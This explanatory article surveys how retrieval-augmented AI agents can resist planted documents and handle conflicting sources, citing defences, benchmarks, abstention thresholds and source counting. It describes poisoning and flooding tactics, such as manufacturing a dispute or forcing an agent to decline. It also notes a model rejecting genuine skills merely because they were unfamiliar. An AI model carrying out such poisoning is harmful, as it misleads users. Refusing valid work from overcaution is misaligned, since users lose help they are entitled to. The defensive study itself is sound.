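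Suppose there are five documents, numbered by rank, and the largest consistent sets are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}. ReliabilityRAG uses {1, 2, 3} because document 3 ranks above document 5. Belief merging uses similar sets, called maximal consistent subsets, but there the agent accepts only what follows from all of them, whereas ReliabilityRAG picks one set and discards the others. Checking every possible set is feasible for up to about 20 documents, which have roughly a million subsets.

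If the contradiction checker never makes a mistake, the system keeps exactly the genuine documents whenever they are the majority. The proof assumes that genuine documents never contradict one another and that every planted document contradicts every genuine one. Another theorem allows for some checker errors, but it applies only when attackers control at most a fifth of the documents, and its guarantee approaches certainty only as the number of documents grows. In simulations with ten documents and an imperfect checker, planted documents rarely got into the largest set when there were about three or fewer.

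The table shows the percentage of correct answers to 100 questions from RealtimeQA, with ten documents and at most one planted document that made a false claim.

| | Mistral 7B, nothing planted | Mistral 7B, planted first | Mistral 7B, planted last | GPT-4o mini, nothing planted | GPT-4o mini, planted first | GPT-4o mini, planted last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 64 | 43 | 17 | 77 | 45 | 55 |
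| RobustRAG, keywords | 56 | 53 | 55 | 71 | 67 | 68 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 70 | 70 | 70 | 76 | 70 | 76 |

With so few questions, gaps of a few points could be chance, but ReliabilityRAG's advantage over plain RAG under attack is large. It also avoids RobustRAG's main drawback on long answers, because the model writes from whole documents instead of keywords. When writing short biographies without an attack, Llama 3.2 3B scored 73 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG and 56 with RobustRAG.

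For longer lists of documents, the system draws 20 random pairs of documents, favouring higher ranks, has the model answer from each pair, and looks for the largest consistent set of pairs. Favouring higher ranks gives the first of 50 documents about 10% of the total weight. In a worked example where planted documents have 10% of the weight, Shen and colleagues calculate that the system should give a robust answer at least 97.8% of the time. In a test on RealtimeQA, however, a planted document at the top of the list reached the final set for 61.4% of questions, compared with 0.8% at position 50. The top-ranked document probably got through more often than the calculation suggests because many of the other documents were irrelevant, and discarding them raises the planted document's share of the weight.

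Irrelevant documents also weaken ordinary votes. Shen and colleagues found that, in their search results, only 19% to 31% of the documents for an average question contained the correct answer word for word. Some others may have worded it differently, but a set of ten documents may have only two or three votes for the correct answer. Three planted documents, the most that SearchGEO used, could then match or outnumber those votes despite being well short of half the set.

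### Why no vote survives a planted majority

All these guarantees require the planted documents to be a minority, and a better voting formula can't remove that requirement. Suppose six of ten documents give 1932 as the year the factory opened and four give 1931. The true year could be 1932, with the four planted, or 1931, with the six planted. The agent has the same ten documents either way, so a method that uses nothing else must return the same answer. If the method is guaranteed to withstand four planted documents, that answer must be 1932, which is wrong when the six are planted. With five documents on each side, a method that uses only the documents can't guarantee the right answer in both cases.

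The argument assumes that the planted documents are as convincing as the genuine ones, which a determined attacker can try to achieve. It applies to any method that distinguishes documents only by their content, including the merging operators that satisfy the majority postulate.

An agent can overcome the limit only by using other information, such as trust weights or search rank. Xiang and colleagues avoid using rank because attackers can manipulate it, but Shen and colleagues use it because search engines have fought such manipulation for more than two decades. Rank probably makes many attacks harder, but it offers little protection against WARP, which adds text to pages that agents already retrieve often. Another option is to keep planted documents from being retrieved, as the defences in *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) are designed to do.

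### A short list that contains the right answer

When genuine evidence is in the minority, an agent may still narrow down the possibilities. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) study what a program can learn when only a fraction α of its data is genuine and an adversary may have chosen the rest. If α is half or less, the program can't reliably give one correct answer, for the reason above, so they allow it to return a list. A problem is (m, ε) list-decodably solvable if an efficient algorithm can return at most m answers, at least one of which is within ε of the truth. Balcan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2008.

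Quota merging is enough for simple factual questions. Suppose at least three of ten documents are genuine and give the right answer. A quota of three keeps every answer that at least three documents give, so the list includes the right answer whatever the other seven documents contain. The list has at most three answers, since four would need twelve documents. In general, a quota of α times the number of documents gives a list of at most 1/α answers.

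Measurements are harder, because genuine readings differ slightly from one another. Charikar and colleagues explain that a short list is still possible because planted data that resembles the genuine data can shift an estimate only a little, while planted data that differs a lot forms a separate cluster, which the program can list as another candidate. The error of the best estimate grows roughly in proportion to 1/√α, where α is the genuine share of the data, so it roughly doubles when that share falls from 40% to 10%.

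The program then needs trustworthy information to choose an answer from the list. Charikar and colleagues expect about log(m) verified data points to be enough to pick the right answer from m candidates, so even a long list needs few checks. For the factory, the opening notice alone might be enough to decide between 1931 and 1932.

The list gets long when the share of genuine documents, α, is tiny. If one document is genuine and 99 are planted, α is 1% and the list may need up to 100 entries. The agent also has to guess α in advance, and if its guess is too high, the list may leave out the true answer.

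### A true claim in one document out of ten

Suppose one document in ten gives the true answer, A. If the other nine don't address the question, A wins the vote one to none. But a single planted document giving a false answer would tie the vote.

If the other nine all give the same wrong answer, B, nearly every method rejects A:

| Method | What happens to A |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | loses by 9 votes to 1 |
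| RobustRAG, keywords | appears in one answer but needs two |
| PRA-RAG, subsets of three | 84 of the 120 subsets leave out its document, so the smallest ball probably forms around those |
| RAGSentinel | its document is probably an outlier, so the system drops it |
| ReliabilityRAG | the nine documents for B form the largest consistent set, even if A's document ranks first |
| List of answers with at least two documents | left off |
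| List of answers with at least one document | kept, along with B |

If the nine documents instead give nine different wrong answers, majority voting ends in a ten-way tie. RobustRAG discards every keyword, which leaves the model with only its memory. In ReliabilityRAG, each of the largest consistent sets has just one document, so the system picks the top-ranked document and gives the true answer only if that document contains it.

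Voting can also discard a lone document that doesn't contradict the others. If nine pages give 1963 as the birth year of the basketball player Michael Jordan and one gives 1956 for the professor of the same name, a contradiction checker may treat the two years as a conflict, and ReliabilityRAG would then drop the page about the professor. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their system assumes a consistent majority, which may not exist for ambiguous questions. They suggest that a future version could look for several highly ranked consistent sets and summarise each one, or ask the user what they meant.

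Suppose nine documents contradict one. If a method uses only the documents' contents and always rejects a lone planted document, it must also reject a true document with the same content. The agent can do better if it finds out where the nine came from. If all nine are reprints of one story, they should count as one vote, which makes the vote 1 to 1.

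## Choosing between one answer, a report of the dispute and no answer

A 1 to 1 split between documents doesn't show which answer is true, but the agent still has to reply. It can give one answer, report the dispute or decline to answer. The right choice depends on why the documents disagree, how confident the agent is and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### Matching the answer to the cause

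Cattan and colleagues built the CONFLICTS benchmark on the idea that the cause of a conflict determines the right form of answer. It contains 458 search queries with about nine Google results each. Two annotators independently judged whether and why each query's results disagreed, then resolved their differences, and a third reviewed the outcome.

A model can fail this test even if it finds the right fact. Asked when season 5 of *Prison Break* came out, one model gave the correct date, April 4, 2017, but also gave May 30, from an inaccurate page. The response failed because it should have left out the false date.

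Models often failed to recognise the cause. The best of the five tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, named the right category for 65.3% of queries, and the worst for 53.1%. The researchers then measured how often models answered in the expected form with no category, after predicting one, and with the annotators' category. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning mode on.

| Category | Queries | Expected answer | No category | Predicted category | True category |
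|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | one clear answer, without alternatives or doubts | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 115 | the compatible answers combined, not framed as a debate | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | a neutral summary of the debate | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 67 | the current or correct answer | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |

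Giving the models the true category raised the share of answers in the expected form by 24 percentage points on average across all the models, and giving them a predicted category raised it by 9. For questions with one right answer, models included it in 86% to 94% of responses in every condition, so the category mainly improved how they presented what they had found.

The models tended to give only one view of disputed topics, or lean heavily towards it, but often hedged or mentioned several possibilities when a question had one correct answer. A general instruction to be more cautious would therefore reduce one-sided answers but increase unnecessary hedging.

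Khatri and colleagues found a much smaller benefit when they repeated the test in 2026. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode off, answered in the expected form 87.9% of the time without a category, 91.6% with a predicted one and 95.3% with the true one. The original figures for that setting were 65.7%, 75.1% and 88.0%. They attributed the difference to a more lenient judge, which was a language model. Under a second judge, only the true category still helped.

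Neither study showed its judges the search results, so the judges could check whether a response read like a neutral summary but not whether it gave each view the weight its evidence deserved.

Khatri and colleagues also took 96 queries whose search results did not conflict and rewrote one result for each to give a wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52% of these cases as misinformation and 28% as having no conflict. It put the other 20% in categories that would lead an agent to treat the false claim as a valid alternative, one side of a debate or the result of a difference in dates.

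Removing publication dates from the results did not measurably change how well models recognised outdated information. The researchers think that models rely on phrases such as "as of" instead, so an attacker might be able to pass off a false claim as an update just by wording it like one. But if a model wrongly labels a minority view as misinformation, the agent will leave it out altogether, and Khatri and colleagues warn that someone could misuse these labels to suppress such views.

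### Several right answers mixed with false ones

The Michael Jordan example comes from RAMDocs, a dataset in which Wang and colleagues combined several causes of conflict in the same question. Each of its 500 questions has one to three right answers, each supported by one to three documents. They also added up to two documents with a false answer and up to two irrelevant or low-quality ones. A response scores only if it includes every right answer and no false ones, so an agent can't do well by always choosing one answer or by always listing every answer it finds.

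The same paper proposes a system called MADAM-RAG, which works in four steps:

1. A separate agent reads each document and answers from that document alone.
2. An aggregator, which is another call to the same language model, compares the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation.
3. Each agent reads the aggregator's explanation and keeps or revises its own answer.
4. The debate ends when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds.

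The table shows the scores for Llama 3.3 70B. The questions in AmbigDocs have several right answers. Those in FaithEval have one right answer, but some of the documents are false. Astute RAG, an earlier system, sorts the documents and the model's own knowledge into consistent groups and answers from the most reliable group.

| | AmbigDocs | FaithEval | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents in one prompt | 54.2% | 27.3% | 32.6% |
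| Astute RAG | 46.8% | 37.1% | 31.8% |
| MADAM-RAG | 58.2% | 43.1% | 34.4% |

The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 11.4 points on ambiguity and 15.8 on misinformation, but each figure compares MADAM-RAG with the weaker of two competing methods, which is a different method in each case. Against the stronger method, the gains are 4 and 6 points. On RAMDocs, which combines both problems, the gain is 1.8 points, or nine questions out of 500. With the other two models, Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o mini, it is 5.6 and 3 points.

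MADAM-RAG helped when the right answers had uneven support. In a test on 200 questions with two right answers each, exactly one document supported one answer, and one, two or three documents supported the other. As the imbalance grew, performance with a single prompt fell by up to 8% because the model more often left out the answer with less support. MADAM-RAG's performance changed little because the single document supporting that answer still had its own agent.

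MADAM-RAG gives every document its own agent, including planted ones. Adding one to three false documents reduced performance by 46% for both the single prompt and Astute RAG. MADAM-RAG also got worse, but it still performed better than both.

### Later attempts

More calls to the model don't necessarily help. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) varied only how the system chose which documents to use, with the same documents and answering model throughout. The simplest method asked a model to rate each document's relevance once, from 0 to 5, and kept the highest-rated ones. The paper also tested repeating the ratings, adding separate checks for consistency and conflict, and taking a vote over three answers. None was reliably better than the single rating.

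With five documents in the prompt, the single rating raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 69.6% to 76.4% on CONFLICTS questions with one right answer. On RAMDocs, it raised the score only from 21.6% to 22.8%, and all five models scored between 14% and 23%. The small gain isn't surprising, because a page with a false birth year for Michael Jordan is just as relevant as one with the right year. The models had at most 70 billion parameters, and the study didn't include a full debate like MADAM-RAG, so today's leading models or such a debate might do better.

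Results on artificial documents can also mislead. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) adapts RAMDocs to a mixture of Chinese and English and tests a system that also extracts an answer from each document before combining the answers. The system beat a single call to a language model on the original texts, but those texts were so formulaic that a simple rule-based program got a perfect score. When the wording was more natural, the system did worse than the single call.

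An agent can also remove contradictory claims before answering. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) reports that models tend to discard too much evidence when they judge it directly, and that locating each contradiction first preserves more. But an agent shouldn't remove every apparent contradiction when a question has several right answers, such as Michael Jordan's birth year, since more than one person has that name.

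Training can teach a model when to decline to answer. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) trained four models to write out their reasoning in a fixed order. The model first judges whether each document supports an answer, then names the type of conflict, then either answers with citations or refuses. The test had 736 questions, 128 of which came with documents too weak to support any answer.

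Always answering would be the right decision for 82.6% of these questions, and no untrained model did clearly better than that. The trained models correctly decided whether to answer 92.7% to 97.6% of the time. Their refusal F1, a score that is high only if a model refuses most of the questions it should and few of the others, was at least 0.826, compared with at most 0.429 before training. The training taught them to recognise weak evidence, which is a different skill from recognising false evidence, and they were not consistently better at finding the right answer when there was only one.

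*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with conflicts between a document and the model's own memory. Its system, TCR, calculates three scores: how well the document matches the question in meaning, how factually consistent it is with the question, and whether the model can probably answer from memory. The model receives these scores along with the question, and a person can inspect them. Compared with ordinary prompting, TCR reduced the rate at which misleading text overrode the model's knowledge by 29.3 points. However, it doesn't compare documents with one another, and a conflict with the model's memory doesn't show that the document is wrong, because the memory may be outdated.

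### When to decline

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs 4, and declining is worth 0. If the agent's best answer has probability p of being right, answering is worth on average

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points and no answer scores zero. The agent should answer only if it is more than c/(1 + c) confident, because otherwise its expected score from answering isn't positive. This threshold is 50% if a wrong answer loses one point, 80% if it loses four and 90% if it loses nine.

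In the running example, the careful source alone makes A 95% likely, so the agent should answer A. If four ordinary pages researched the question separately and support B, the probability of A falls to 79%, and the agent should decline to answer. If the four are unchecked copies of one page, A is still 93% likely, and the agent should answer A. Counting copies as separate sources can therefore lead an agent to decline when it has good evidence for an answer.

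A report of the dispute may be more useful than no answer. If it is worth 0.3 points to the user, the agent should give a single answer only when 5p − 4 is above 0.3, which raises the threshold to 86%. A report is worth more to someone who has time to check the evidence than to someone who must act at once. A report can also do harm if it makes a false claim look respectable. Hossain and colleagues' EvidentialRAG chooses among the same three responses, but it uses the same cut-offs for every question, however harmful a mistake would be.

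The threshold is useful only if the agent's confidence is accurate, and planted evidence can make a model confident in a false answer. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three small models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt told the models to abstain if the five passages they were given didn't contain enough information. In one condition, none of the passages contained the answer. In another, one of the five gave a false answer, such as the wrong singer for a song.

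The models answered at most 1% of the questions when the passages lacked the answer, but 41.6% when one passage was false. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the second figure only to 37.8%, because the instruction made them check whether the passages contained an answer, and the false passage contained one.

Setiawan also had each model answer from memory and abstain if that answer differed from the one based on the passages. This reduced the share of misleading questions they answered to 13.3%. But when the evidence was good, the models declined about half the questions they had previously answered correctly. The test was also unusually hard because no other passage contradicted the false one, whereas an agent that finds a contradicting page has a reason to look further.

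### Whether to search again

One more search is worth making if it could improve the agent's response enough to outweigh the penalty for searching. Suppose four independent ordinary pages have reduced the probability of A to 79%, so the agent would decline to answer and score 0. It can also look up an official record that is independent of everything it has read and is right 95% of the time. If the record supports A, A becomes 99% likely. If it supports B, B becomes 83% likely. Either way, the agent can now answer, and it will be right 95% of the time, for an average score of 0.95 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.75. The search is therefore worth making if the penalty for it is less than 0.75 points.

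Another independent ordinary page would be worth much less. There is a 56% chance that it supports A, which would raise A to 85% and make answering worth 0.25 points on average. If it supports B, the agent still declines to answer. The search is therefore worth about 0.56 × 0.25 = 0.14 points. A copy of a page already read is worth nothing, since it can't change the response. After finding a conflict, an agent should look for the original record or a source with separate access to the facts, instead of repeating the query and collecting more pages like the ones it has.

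Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, show that more searching can make a model worse at declining to answer. They tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no definite answer because they concerned the unknown, rested on a false assumption or left out necessary details. Letting the models search raised their average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions they properly declined from 54.7% to 47.7%. With OpenAI's o4-mini, accuracy levelled off after about seven searches, while its ability to decline kept falling.

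Search results strongly affected whether models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Six models declined 89% to 99% of the time when all the relevant documents indicated that the question had no answer, but only 16% to 20% of the time when all those documents seemed to support one. Documents indicating that there was no answer made up just 13% to 22% of what the models retrieved for such questions, since people mostly write about what they know. An agent should therefore not treat some support for an answer, even after a long search, as proof that the question has one.

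### Always reporting both sides

An agent could avoid these calculations by reporting every answer it finds. It would then keep valid answers that few sources support, such as the one on the lone page about Professor Jordan, or one from a careful source that contradicts nine reprints of a mistake.

If an agent always reports both sides when sources disagree, anyone can manufacture a controversy with one page. Suppose nine independent ordinary pages support A, one planted page supports B, and each page multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 1.5. Even if the agent trusts the planted page as much as the others, the odds of A rise from even to 1.5⁸, or about 26 to 1, which is a probability of 96%. An agent with an 80% threshold for giving a single answer would answer A, while one that always reports both sides would tell the user that sources disagree.

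*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a catalogue of bias in journalism, defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. It cites a 2020 study by Barrera and colleagues to argue that a false claim can sway readers even when a fact-check accompanies it. If so, an agent that repeats a planted claim can mislead readers even if it adds that the claim is probably wrong.

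Pressure from users seems less likely to cause false balance. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested how three models responded to users who were sceptical of science, and none responded by presenting both sides as equal. A Llama model used about three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus. However, the study varied what users wrote, not which documents the models read.

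A flooder may also be satisfied if the agent gives no answer. A company with an unsafe product, for example, may only need to keep an agent from calling the product dangerous. If the agent declines to answer whenever documents conflict, one planted page is enough to stop it from answering. A confidence threshold makes this harder but still favours the flooder. If an agent in the running example wrongly treats all the ordinary pages as independent, four planted pages are enough to stop it from answering, whereas it takes eleven to make it answer B.

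An attacker might also stop an agent from answering by planting pages that call the question unanswerable. Xie and colleagues added ten such documents per question to the collection their models searched, hoping the models would decline more often when they should. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by only half a point. This is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers suspect that many of the added documents ranked too low for the models to find, and an attacker would try to make them rank higher.

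An agent can resist both tactics better if it counts origins instead of pages before deciding whether there is a dispute. Any number of unsourced pages supporting B then can't bring the agent below its threshold, while a single page with its own evidence still gets a mention unless the other evidence is much stronger. The agent must also judge new or obscure claims on their evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead rejected genuine OpenClaw skills because they were unfamiliar.

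### What a useful report contains

Cattan and colleagues ask for a neutral summary of the different views, but a neutral summary can still be of little help. One response they approved says that historians debate the origin of the hot dog and that Frankfurt and Vienna both claim to be the birthplace of the sausage it came from. A reader can't tell from this whether either city has evidence for its claim, or whether anything could settle the question.

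A report should list the competing claims, where each came from, how many independent origins each has, and what would settle the matter. For the factory, it might read:

> I found two opening years for the factory. A newspaper notice from May 1931 announces that it will open that June. Twelve websites give 1932, but eleven of them repeat the twelfth, which cites no source. The evidence favours 1931, although the notice shows only when the owners planned to open. The factory's first wage records would probably settle the question.

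An agent can list the claims by using a quota that keeps every answer with enough support, but it still has to check that the claims are about the same thing. If 1931 were the year construction finished and 1932 the year production began, there would be no dispute to report. Naming the origin of each claim lets the reader check it and notice any interest a source has in the answer.

Counting origins also prevents the twelve websites from looking like twelve independent sources. The agent often can't tell whether pages share an origin, and in that case it should tell the user so instead of guessing a number. It should also state which year the evidence favors, because listing both without comment would suggest that they are equally likely.

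If the agent can find the wage records itself, it should do so before it reports a dispute. Some disputes have no such record, such as whether humans are fundamentally good or evil, which is one of the queries in Cattan and colleagues' paper. For a question like that, the agent should explain what each side means by "good" and "evil" and say that no document will settle it.
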